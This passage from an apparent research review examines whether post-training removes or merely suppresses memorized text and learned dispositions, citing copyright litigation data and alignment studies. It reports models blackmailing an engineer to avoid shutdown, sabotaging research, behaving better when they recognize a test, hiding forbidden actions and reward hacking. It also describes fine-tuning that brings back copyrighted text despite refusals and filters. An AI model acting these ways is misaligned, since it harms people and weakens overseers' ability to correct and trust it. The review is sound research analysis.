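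Most of the matches are also too short to be good evidence of memorization. Of the 14 that OpenAI's expert found in the books, 12 were no longer than 32 words, which is below the usual minimum of roughly 37. The other two were 67 and 122 words long.

OpenAI's expert in the news cases also ran a test that didn't depend on what users asked. He submitted prompts about 710 randomly chosen articles and found no recitation in more than 68,000 responses. But the models may have memorized very few of these articles. Experts for three groups of publishers used over 250 million prompts, special settings and models that the public can't use, and still obtained text from fewer than 2.6% of their clients' works. If that share held for the random sample, the models could have recited at most about 18 of the 710 articles, and the test would be informative about refusal only for those.

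Counts from chat logs also depend heavily on what counts as a match. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Microsoft says Copilot chat logs undercut New York Times copyright claims*, reports Microsoft's figure that 59,545 of 8.2 million Copilot conversations shared at least 16 words with the publishers' articles. That is about 0.7%, roughly 6,000 times the rate OpenAI's expert found for news in ChatGPT. However, the products and the matching criteria both differ, and a 16-word threshold would include many ordinary quotations. Copilot can also search the web, so some of the shared text may have come from a page it had just retrieved rather than from memory.

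The plaintiffs dispute OpenAI's account. The Authors Guild's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) states that the models reproduce copyrighted material for users, but the public version omits the supporting evidence. In a July 2026 motion, The New York Times (2026) and the other publishers asked the court to bar OpenAI from using the sample of 20 million conversations. They had originally asked for 120 million. They allege that OpenAI deleted relevant records after the court ordered it to keep them, and that it mishandled the sampling.

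If the allegations are true, the actual rate of recitation could be higher than the sample suggests. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) summarizes an October filing in which OpenAI repeated its figure of 24 matches. The publishers were still waiting for a summary-judgment ruling in early November, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

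## What returns when a post-trained model is fine-tuned again

Post-training mostly suppresses memorized text instead of removing it. When researchers fine-tuned several post-trained models on one novelist's books, the models began to recite long passages by other authors. They recited more from popular books, which they had probably memorized most strongly. That doesn't show that the models were worse at withholding those books before they were fine-tuned again.

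### How fine-tuning can separate suppression from removal

A model that doesn't recite a passage may have lost it or may only be avoiding it. Fine-tuning the model again can sometimes show which, but the new data must exclude the passage so that the model can't relearn it from there. If the model then recites the passage at length, the words must already have been in its weights. If it doesn't, the result is inconclusive, because different training might have recovered the passage.

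The switchable version of ParaPO already gave evidence of suppression, but its developers had deliberately trained the model to quote under one setting. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* looks for suppression in GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1, commercial models that the researchers had not post-trained themselves. They fine-tuned each model to expand a plot summary into a full scene, as a company building a writing assistant might. They then tested the models on 81 copyrighted books that were not in the fine-tuning data. For 30 of the books, they fine-tuned on other work by the same author. For the other 51, they fine-tuned only on work by Haruki Murakami, who wrote none of them.

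Before this training, GPT-4o expanded the summaries in its own words, and its longest match with any of the 81 books was 26 words. After fine-tuning on Murakami, it produced 467 consecutive words of *The Hunger Games*, or about 630 tokens. Guesswork can't explain a match that long, because even a model that gave every correct token a probability of 0.9 would produce the passage less than once in 10^28 tries.

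Murakami's style doesn't explain the recitation either. When the researchers repeated the test with five randomly chosen pairs of training author and test author, the models recited about as much of each test book as they had after training on Murakami.

### How the study counts recited text

The study's main measure, coverage, is the share of a book's words that fall in at least one matching run of five or more words. This is much looser than the coverage measure used earlier for open-weight models, which counted only 50-token matches. The researchers had each model attempt every passage 100 times, compared each attempt with the whole book and pooled the matches.

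Suppose a book consists of one 20-word sentence: "The ferry left at dawn, and Ruth stood on the pier until the last smoke from its funnel was gone." One attempt includes "The ferry left at dawn, but nobody waved", which matches five words. Another includes "It was cold, and Ruth stood on the pier alone", which matches six. Together they cover 11 of the 20 words, so coverage is 55%. The two matches are also adjacent in the book, so they merge into an 11-word stretch, although neither attempt reproduced more than six words in a row.

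The researchers discount a match if the summary contains the same words in the same order, for five words or more.

### Three stages of Llama 3.1 405B

Meta released both the base model and the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 405B, so the researchers could measure the same books at three stages.

| Stage | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Base model | up to 92.0% |
| After instruction tuning | 10.5% to 24.5% |
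| After further fine-tuning on Murakami | 49.7% to 80.3% |

Instruction tuning removed most of the recitation, and fine-tuning on Murakami then restored most of it. The same happened with two French novels even though the new training data was entirely in English, so the French wording must have survived instruction tuning.

The highest coverage after the last stage was still below the base model's. Instruction tuning may have erased some text, or the Murakami training may have failed to bring it out. The base model may also have responded differently to the test prompts because it had no training in following requests. This last possibility makes the rise from the second stage to the third easier to interpret than the fall from the first to the second.

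This comparison nearly answers the title question, but the published ranges don't show how each book changed. If the book with 92.0% coverage in the base model still had 24.5% after instruction tuning, that would suggest that instruction tuning controls strongly memorized text less well. If the same book had fallen to 10.5%, that would suggest the opposite. The ranges are compatible with both. To tell which is true, we would need the three figures for each book, and preferably the probability of each passage in the base model.

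### Doubts about short matches

In September 2026, Cooper argued that coverage isn't a valid measure of memorization. One objection is that a five-word match is far too short, since the usual minimum is about 37 words. After fine-tuning, GPT-4o's coverage of John Grisham's *The Client* was 47.2%, but the model never recited more than 20 consecutive words of the passage it was asked for. In 24 of 243 combinations of book and model, Cooper found coverage between 20% and 51% but no such run longer than 20 words.

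Cooper also objects that the summaries may reveal some of the wording, because the researchers generated them from the actual passages. In the ferry example, the summary might be "Ruth watches from the pier as the ferry leaves at dawn". A model that had never seen the book could easily turn this into "Ruth stood on the pier", which matches five words. The researchers' correction wouldn't remove this match, because the summary doesn't contain those five words in a row.

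The standard way to settle this is to run the whole procedure on books published after the models were trained, because any coverage of those books would have to come from chance or from the summaries. Cooper criticizes the study for not running this test.

To check for chance, the researchers compared 30 of the books with passages that the fine-tuned models had written for unrelated books, and found an average coverage of 11.1%. With the right summaries, average coverage was 35.2% for same-author training and 48.5% for Murakami training. But this check can't measure leakage, because a summary of an unrelated book contains no information about the book being tested.

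The 11.1% is also higher than unmodified GPT-4o's average of 7.4%, even though GPT-4o had the right summaries. Fine-tuning on novels probably makes a model write more like a novelist and so produce more of the short phrases that novels share. Some of the rise in coverage after fine-tuning therefore does not depend on memory of the test book.

A further check partly answers the objection about leakage. The researchers measured the overlap between each summary and its passage in four ways, and compared it with the longest match the model produced. Across 73,170 passage-model pairs, the correlations were between −0.02 and 0.08. If the long matches came from the summaries, passages with more revealing summaries should have had longer matches. The check is weaker evidence about short matches, because it considers only the longest match for each passage. Leakage could also raise coverage for all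 passages without producing any correlation, if every summary gave away a similar amount.

### What the long runs show

The long runs are much better evidence, and Cooper accepts that a model couldn't assemble a 200-word run from a summary. Among runs of more than 20 words, 39.9% of GPT-4o's, 21.1% of Gemini's and 14.3% of DeepSeek's also came from a part of the book that the summary didn't describe. GPT-4o produced the same passage of *Midnight's Children* in response to summaries of two other scenes. A summary can't reveal the wording of a passage it doesn't describe, though it may supply names and themes that help the model recall it.

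The current version of the paper breaks down coverage by match length, which the version Cooper criticized did not do. The table gives the share of covered words by the length of the longest run that includes them.

| Length of run | Training on the same author | Training on Murakami |
|---|---|---|
| 5–9 words | 89.8% | 76.6% |
| 10–19 words | 6.7% | 11.7% |
| 20–49 words | 1.8% | 6.1% |
| 50 words or more | 1.7% | 5.6% |

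Most of the coverage comes from runs that would not count as memorization by the usual standard. Counting only runs of at least 50 words lowers average coverage to roughly 0.6% of a book after training on the same author and 2.7% after training on Murakami.

Coverage was far above average for a few books. Runs of at least 50 words covered 68.9% of *Coraline* and 43.6% of both *The Hunger Games* and *Twilight* in GPT-4o's output, and 41.6% of *Sapiens* in Gemini's. These figures are the best evidence that large parts of some books survived post-training. The headline figure of 85–90% coverage is much weaker evidence because it includes short matches.

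The method also does not give a reader a usable copy, because the recited pieces are scattered through 100 attempts at each passage and putting them in order requires the original book. Cooper estimates that generating the text with GPT-4o alone cost at least $11,500.

### Which training data brings text back

Post-training would be very fragile if almost any further training could bring back memorized text. The researchers tested whether it could by replacing Murakami's novels with other training data, but they tested the resulting models on only one book, *The Handmaid's Tale*. Virginia Woolf's public-domain novels brought back about as much text as Murakami's, and short machine-written stories brought back much less. The runs in the table are the longest that a model produced in a single attempt.

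| Model | Coverage after machine-written stories | Coverage after Murakami | Longest run after machine-written stories | Longest run after Murakami |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19.4% | 72.3% | 18 words | 425 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28.2% | 70.8% | 64 words | 326 words |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 20.3% | 50.6% | 90 words | 244 words |

The conference abstract of *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* calls the result of fine-tuning on machine-written stories "near-zero extraction". Cooper objects that 19.4% can't be near zero here but count as memorization of nearly a fifth of a book in the main experiment. Runs of 64 and 90 words are also long enough to count as recitation by the usual standard. Fine-tuning on machine-written stories therefore brought back some text, though far less than fine-tuning on novels did.

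All the models were trained on the same task, so the task alone doesn't account for the difference. The researchers attribute it to pretraining. Woolf's novels were almost certainly in the models' pretraining data, whereas the machine-written stories probably weren't. They cite a 2026 study by Kotha and Liang, which found that repeating pretraining data during fine-tuning revived knowledge from pretraining, even when the fine-tuning task was unrelated.

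Supervised fine-tuning may also have rewarded recall directly. The target in each training example is the exact wording of a passage. If the model has memorized that passage, recalling it is the best way to predict the next word, so training strengthens the habit of answering a summary from memory. A machine-written story isn't in the model's memory, so training on one can only teach it to compose. On this account, the fine-tuning both loosened the control that post-training had imposed and taught the model to do the opposite.

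A third possibility is style. A model trained on simple stories will tend to write simple prose, which rarely matches a literary novel.

Fine-tuning on literary novels published after the models' training would help separate these explanations, because those novels have the right style but the models couldn't have memorized them. If the models then reproduced as much of *The Handmaid's Tale* as they did after fine-tuning on Woolf's novels, neither overlap with pretraining nor practice at recall would be necessary for the effect. If they reproduced little of it, style alone would not be enough to produce the effect.

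### Do models spring back to pretraining?

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that further fine-tuning tends to return post-trained models to the behaviour they learned in pretraining. They call this tendency elasticity.

Ji and colleagues treat a language model as a way of compressing text. If a model gives a token probability p, an efficient code can store that token in log2(1/p) bits. A token with a probability of 0.5 takes one bit, and one with a probability of 0.999 takes about 0.0014 bits. Training a model to predict text therefore also shortens the code for that text. Pretraining uses far more text than post-training, so its text accounts for most of the total code length. They deduce from compression theory that further fine-tuning damages what the model learned in post-training much more than what it learned in pretraining, possibly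 by orders of magnitude.

A simplified calculation shows how the amount of data could matter this much. Let the pretraining data have N tokens at an average of A bits each, and the post-training data n tokens at an average of B bits each. Suppose the weights minimize the total, N × A + n × B. Near a minimum, a very small change in the weights leaves the total the same, so

N × (change in A) + n × (change in B) = 0

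change in B = −(N/n) × (change in A)

With 10 trillion pretraining tokens and 10 billion post-training tokens, N/n is 1,000. A change in the weights that saves 0.0001 bits per pretraining token then adds 0.1 bits per post-training token. The model's predictions hardly improve on the pretraining data but get noticeably worse on the post-training data.

The same sum suggests that repetition might matter, because a passage that occurs a thousand times counts a thousand times in N × A. Forgetting it would therefore lengthen the code far more than forgetting a passage that occurs once. This supports the idea that post-training has weaker control over strongly memorized text, but only as a prediction.

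The calculation relies on assumptions that real models may not meet. Developers post-train a model after pretraining it, rather than training on both kinds of data at once, so the weights may fit the post-training examples much better than their small number would suggest. The equation also holds only for very small changes, and it doesn't determine their direction. It equally allows a change that greatly improves predictions on the post-training data while slightly worsening those on the pretraining data. Which way a model moves depends on what the new training data contains.

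Ji and colleagues also tested models of several types and sizes. Performance fell quickly at first during further fine-tuning, then much more slowly once the models had returned to their pretraining behaviour. On its own, this pattern is weak evidence of elasticity, because ordinary training also slows as a model gets close to fitting the new data.

The effect was also stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining data. This is more informative, and it fits the hypothesis that post-training control weakens against strongly memorized text, since larger models in the same family memorize more. But larger models may also learn faster from new examples of any kind, which would make them revert faster regardless of memorization. The finding also concerns a model's behaviour in general, so it doesn't show whether, within one model, the most strongly memorized passages return first.

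The results for *The Handmaid's Tale* limit how far the idea of springing back applies to recitation. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on machine-written stories raised its coverage of the book from 6.3% to 19.4%, but its longest run stayed at 18 words. If nearly any disturbance returned a model to its pretraining behaviour, this fine-tuning should have brought back much more of the book.

### Why popular books return most

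The fine-tuned models tended to reproduce more of the books that had more ratings on the website Goodreads. The rank correlation between number of ratings and average coverage was 0.704, which is consistent with models memorizing famous books more. The books reproduced most were also similar across the three models, with correlations of at least 0.90. Shared training data would explain this similarity, but the models also worked from the same summaries, which could make their short matches similar.

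Google's output filter probably weakens the correlation. Gemini sometimes returned an empty response with a code for recitation and the title of the book. A filter outside the model blocked these responses, though *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* calls them refusals. It affected bestsellers such as *Twilight* and *Fifty Shades of Grey*. GPT-4o produced 716 separate runs of more than 20 words from *Fifty Shades of Grey*, while Gemini produced 69.

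The same correlation would appear if post-training had controlled every book equally well, so it doesn't show that post-training had less control over popular books all along. In the earlier example, each token of a 100-token passage had a probability of 0.999 until refusal training cut the first token's to 0.001. If that passage comes from a popular book, and the training makes the same cut in an equally long passage from an obscure book, whose other tokens stay at 0.9, the model will rarely recite the popular passage and almost never recite the obscure one. If further fine-tuning then raises the first token's probability to 0.5 in both, the model will recite the popular passage 45% of the time but the obscure one only about once in 68,000 tries, even though post-training and fine-tuning changed both passages in the same way.

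The study's results for individual books allow a rough check on how GPT-4o behaved before fine-tuning. The table compares the ten books with the highest coverage after fine-tuning and the ten with the lowest.

| Average for GPT-4o | Ten books with the highest coverage | Ten books with the lowest coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage before fine-tuning | 9.6% | 5.0% |
| Coverage after fine-tuning | 76.6% | 22.5% |
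| Longest run before fine-tuning | 17 words | 16 words |
| Longest run after fine-tuning | 342 words | 50 words |

If the amount of text that returned reflects how strongly GPT-4o had memorized each book, its control before fine-tuning was about equally good in both groups. The longest runs were nearly the same length, and all were too short to count as recitation. Coverage was somewhat higher for the first group, which could be a faint sign of weaker control. But both figures are below the 11.1% that fine-tuned models reached on unrelated books, and bestsellers may contain more common phrases.

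The comparison has a floor effect, since GPT-4o recited almost nothing from either group. A more demanding test might have revealed a difference.

It also doesn't measure refusal. The researchers asked GPT-4o to write a passage from a summary, and it did so without reciting, so it had no reason to decline. They report that all three commercial models refuse direct requests for long excerpts from copyrighted books, but they give no refusal rates for individual books. Their results would let others measure those rates on texts that a closed model is known to have memorized. Researchers could directly ask the original GPT-4o for passages that it recited at length after fine-tuning, and for passages from books that it recited little of, and count how often it declined each.

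## Whether the findings extend to other deeply learned behaviours

The findings about memorized text extend only partly to other behaviour. Post-training often leaves a model's older tendencies in place, much as it leaves memorized passages in the weights. But the few experiments that varied the amount of pretraining text supporting a tendency don't show that more of this text makes the tendency harder to change. In one, models pretrained on more toxic text became less toxic after post-training.

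### From passages to dispositions

A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way across many situations, such as a tendency to flatter or deceive users. The argument that findings about recitation extend to dispositions assumes that post-training suppresses memorized text without removing it, and that models store and control dispositions in much the same way as memorized passages. If both assumptions are true, post-training should be least reliable at controlling the dispositions that a model learned most deeply in pretraining.

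*RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) contains an early version of this idea. Further training made language models less likely to produce toxic text unprompted, but some prompts still led them to produce it. The paper suggested that the models might be "memorizing" toxicity, and raised the question of whether some kinds are harder to forget than others.

Memorized text is hard to compare with flattery because researchers can't measure how strongly a model has learned each in the same way. A memorized passage has one known wording, so they can use its probability under the base model. Because flattery has no fixed wording, they can only count how often a model flatters users on some set of prompts, and a different set would give a different figure.

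The average is also weak evidence of how hard the disposition will be to change. Suppose two base models each flatter users in 30% of responses. Model A flatters with probability 0.3 after every prompt. Model B flatters with probability 0.99999 after three prompts in ten and never after the others. If post-training lowers the log-odds of flattery by 5 everywhere, model A's rate falls to 0.3%, while model B's stays at about 30%.

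Recitation is easier to disrupt than a disposition such as flattery, because a few changed words can end it, whereas a model can reword flattery endlessly and still flatter. But recitation may be harder to train away, because reinforcement learning needs good responses to reward. Models often already produce the alternative to a disposition, as Model A does when it gives an honest answer 70% of the time, but they may almost never sample an alternative to a strongly memorized passage. Results on recitation therefore can't settle how well post-training controls dispositions.

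### Whether old dispositions survive post-training

There is fairly good evidence that other deeply learned behaviours survive post-training. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Lee and colleagues, which found that DPO bypasses the mechanism behind toxic output without removing it. Shifting the trained model's internal states in one direction was enough to undo the protection against toxic output. This resembles the result for the switchable version of ParaPO, where the model could quote again when its prompt allowed it.

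*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result in a commercial model. It uses fictional scenarios in which an AI agent can reach its goal by doing something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In one scenario, about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

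Kutasov and colleagues think that the model treats such a prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and falls back on what it learned about AI characters in pretraining, many of them from science fiction. Its safety training at the time was mostly ordinary chats, with almost no examples of an agent using tools. A simpler reading is that the model was playing a different character. Either way, post-training had changed how the model behaves as "Claude" more than what it could do under another name.

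A low score after training can also overstate how much the model has changed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% for misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests, partly because it had become better at recognizing them as tests. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that the rate rose to roughly 8% when researchers suppressed the model's internal signal that it was being tested.

None of this shows that the dispositions with the most support in pretraining survive best, which is what the argument predicts.

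### More toxic text, less toxicity after training

Li and colleagues came closest to testing that prediction. They trained versions of OLMo 1B, a small open model, on the same clean web text plus text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25% of the training text. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic and scored the output's toxicity from 0 to 100.

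As expected, adding 4chan text to the training data made the base model more toxic. On prompts about minority groups from ToxiGen, the toxicity score was 41.4 without 4chan text and 49.5 when it made up 10% of the data. After DPO, the model trained with 4chan text was less toxic than the one trained without it.

| Share of 4chan text in pretraining | ToxiGen score after SFT | ToxiGen score after DPO | RealToxicityPrompts score after DPO |
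|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.3 | 38.9 | 29.7 |
| 5% | 38.4 | 33.9 | 19.9 |
| 10% | 37.6 | 27.5 | 13.0 |
| 15% | 37.5 | 26.9 | 13.2 |
| 20% | 38.2 | 29.3 | 16.0 |

DPO lowered the ToxiGen score by about 22 points in the model trained with 10% forum text and by only 2.5 points in the model trained without any. SFT made much less difference. The result was even clearer with weak steering, which reduced the score to 16.3 in the model with 10% forum text and 36.3 in the model without any, and hardly affected either model's ability to predict ordinary text.

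Li and colleagues explain this by how models represent concepts. A model has more concepts than dimensions in its internal state, so some concepts have to share directions. They define the entanglement of concept i as

entanglement(i) = the largest |v(i) · v(j)| over all other concepts j

where v(i) is the direction for concept i, scaled to length one. A value near one means that changing this concept in the model will also change another. In a tiny model trained on artificial sequences, a rare pattern became less entangled as its share of the data grew. Li and colleagues didn't compute entanglement in OLMo. But they found that simple classifiers reading its internal states recognized toxic text more accurately in the model with 25% forum text, by 0.67 to 1.18 percentage points on average.

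A model that has seen more toxic text would then have a clearer internal concept of toxicity, and post-training could act on that concept with less damage to everything else. Chen and colleagues explain ParaPO's effect similarly.

This is good evidence against a simple rule that more pretraining on a behaviour makes it harder to control, but much weaker evidence about very deeply learned behaviour. The benefit levelled off at 10% to 15% forum text and then began to reverse. The base models were also only moderately toxic, and far less predictable than a model reciting a strongly memorized passage. OLMo 1B is very small by current standards and was trained here on at most 25.7 billion tokens.

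### Stories about misbehaving AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran a larger experiment on how models act when cast as an AI assistant. They trained four models, each with 6.9 billion weights, that differed only in their training text about AI. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with most material about AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% machine-written documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes situations for one model and well for the other.

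In the test, each model chose between a good and a bad action. Some questions came from articles, and the documents described similar situations. Others came from textbooks and had no matching documents. The table gives the percentage of bad choices by the base models.

| Pretraining text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
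| Documents about bad AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about good AI added | 9% | 6% |

All four models then went through the same SFT and DPO. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model whose pretraining included text about good AI chose badly on 9% of the article questions, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The pretraining text therefore still affected the models' choices after post-training.

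But the model that had read extra documents about bad AI was better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest the same explanation as Li and colleagues, that early exposure to bad behaviour gives post-training a clearer target.

The amount of supporting text is a poor measure of how deeply a model has learned a disposition, even though repetition is one of the best predictors of memorization. Timing also matters. When Tice and colleagues added documents about bad AI only late in pretraining, the damage could last through post-training. Documents about good AI also worked well when added late. Adding them in the last 1% of training led to bad choices 15.2% of the time after post-training, compared with 13.2% when they were present throughout, although the late version used about a tenth as many documents.

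The 25-point gap after post-training probably overstates how hard dispositions are to change. The safety examples in SFT and DPO mostly dealt with misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, while the test was about deception and power-seeking. Training against deception and power-seeking might have closed much of the gap. The test also used only two-option questions, which reveal less than watching a model act, and the researchers could do only one training run per model.

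Other work suggests that exposure to misaligned examples in pretraining can make misalignment spread more readily later, at least on tasks the model has not learned well. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) fine-tuned models on misaligned examples in one narrow area and measured misalignment elsewhere. As the share of misaligned examples in pretraining rose from 32.5% to 100%, the rate of misalignment elsewhere rose from about 7% to 15% on the hardest task but stayed between 15% and 18% on the easiest. The experiment didn't test how well ordinary post-training suppresses misalignment.

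### What the post-training examples teach

If a disposition's depth decided how hard it is to change, different training data aimed at the same disposition should have roughly similar effects. Kutasov and colleagues found very large differences. Averaged over three tests, covering blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time. They fine-tuned it on several sets of examples:

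- About 10,000 scenarios much like the tests, in which the AI behaves well, only reduced the rate to 15%.
- Similar scenarios, in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons, reduced it to about 3%. With nearly three times as much data, the rate fell to about 1%.
- Chats in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives careful advice worked as well as that larger set, with only 3 million tokens instead of 85 million.

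The researchers started from the same model and the same disposition in each case, so the differences must come from the quality of the examples. In the final step of preparing the advice, they had Claude rewrite each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without that rewriting, the rate was 19%.

The advice data also generalized better. It looks much less like the tests, yet it improved both the test scores and the results of separate automated audits. Training on scenarios like the tests improved the test scores but did not reduce misbehaviour in the audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of two released models trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

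Krishnan and colleagues saw a similar gap when they trained models to say "I don't know". Training can change how a model responds to one kind of prompt while the behaviour can still be elicited in other ways. This explanation does not depend on the behaviour being deeply learned.

The effects of training on the advice data may have carried over unusually broadly. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues, from the same company, also saw narrow effects from their more obvious training data, so the two accounts are compatible.

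### Acting during pretraining

Developers can also try to prevent a problem during pretraining instead of correcting it afterwards, but the methods that work for memorized text do little about dispositions, and vice versa.

Deduplication removes repeated copies of a text from the training data. This should reduce recitation, which rises steeply with repetition. OPT's low recitation rate is consistent with that, since its developers removed duplicates. Most of the effort goes into finding the copies. Deduplication can miss a famous line that thousands of otherwise different pages quote. It also doesn't affect dispositions, because a thousand stories about a treacherous robot can have the same theme but no sentences in common.

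Another approach, the goldfish loss that Hans and colleagues introduced in 2024, omits a fixed share of tokens from the training loss, choosing the same ones each time a passage recurs. The model is therefore never trained to predict those tokens in that passage and has to guess them when reproducing it. If training skips one token in four, a 100-token passage contains 25 such guesses. Even if the model guesses each correctly half the time, it will reproduce the whole passage only about once in 34 million tries.

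The model doesn't learn directly from skipped tokens, so it has to process a third more text to train on the same number of tokens. It can also learn tokens skipped in one copy of a passage from other copies with slightly different wording. The method is designed to let the model learn general patterns, including dispositions.

Leaving data out of pretraining does affect dispositions. Tice and colleagues flagged 9.3% of their pretraining documents and replaced them with other text. This lowered bad choices on the article questions from 45% to 31% and reduced the average score across seven ability tests by about one point. For dangerous knowledge, they cite *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 study by O'Brien and colleagues, as evidence that strict filtering can keep a model ignorant of a chosen technical subject. Filtering has an advantage over suppressing knowledge because later fine-tuning can't bring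 back what the model never learned, but a user can still supply the missing information in a prompt.

For dispositions, keeping a model ignorant of harmful material may make it less safe. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens. Some were trained only on safe text. Others switched, at different points, to data that also included refusals and harmful material rewritten to explain the danger. Under ordinary sampling, the base model trained only on safe text was the least safe, and those that switched after 20% or 60% of pretraining were the safest. After fine-tuning on mathematics problems, which often weakens refusals, models that had the safety data from the start or after 20% did best.

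A model that switches to safety data at 60% is trained on less than half as much of it as a model that has it from the start, so the amount again does not predict the result. The safety data did not obviously reduce ability, with average scores between 35.6% and 37.2% for all four schedules.

In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, adding good examples had a larger effect than filtering, and it doesn't require developers to find every bad document. However, it lowered average ability scores by two to four points and didn't prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on examples of one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly more generally.

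A newer option is to let the model learn dangerous material but confine it to particular modules that developers can switch off. Anthropic has studied a form of pretraining that does this for knowledge with both harmless and dangerous uses. The approach suits knowledge better than a disposition, which may affect every response the model writes.

### Is better post-training enough?

The best argument that post-training is enough to control deeply learned behaviours is that targeted training often works. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude trained other models to improve on public benchmarks for ten kinds of failure, including privacy violations. It worked on one failure at a time, searching the literature and then proposing methods and data. It found fixes that improved scores on the benchmarks for all ten without making the models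 less capable. If deeply learned dispositions resisted post-training in general, Claude should have failed on at least some of the ten.

However, a model can improve on a benchmark without coming under better control. Sonnet 4.5's near-zero blackmail rate came with worse behaviour in unfamiliar situations, and an automated researcher that trains against known benchmarks could produce the same result repeatedly. Lindsey also notes that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Those incidents show that current training is insufficient, but not that pretraining is to blame. Reinforcement learning can also teach bad habits when it rewards cheating, and Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their methods to prevent that.

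The case for acting before post-training rests on situations that nobody thought to include in it. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained models on documents about their intended values before the usual alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could then adopt different values, depending on the documents used. Post-training examples evidently leave much of a model's behaviour unspecified, and what it learned earlier helps to determine that behaviour. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites two 2025 studies as finding that behaviour learned in pretraining is also harder to remove later than behaviour learned in post-training. If so, good dispositions learned in pretraining should last as well as bad ones.

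Kutasov and colleagues tested this kind of early training together with later stages. Documents about Claude's constitution, combined with stories about admirable AI characters, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In a smaller model, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning, which reduced misbehaviour further. Better post-training may therefore be enough for a failure that developers have found and can test properly. For other failures, the model may fall back on what it learned before post-training. Kutasov and colleagues improved that starting point with as little as 14 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AI, without retraining the model from scratch.
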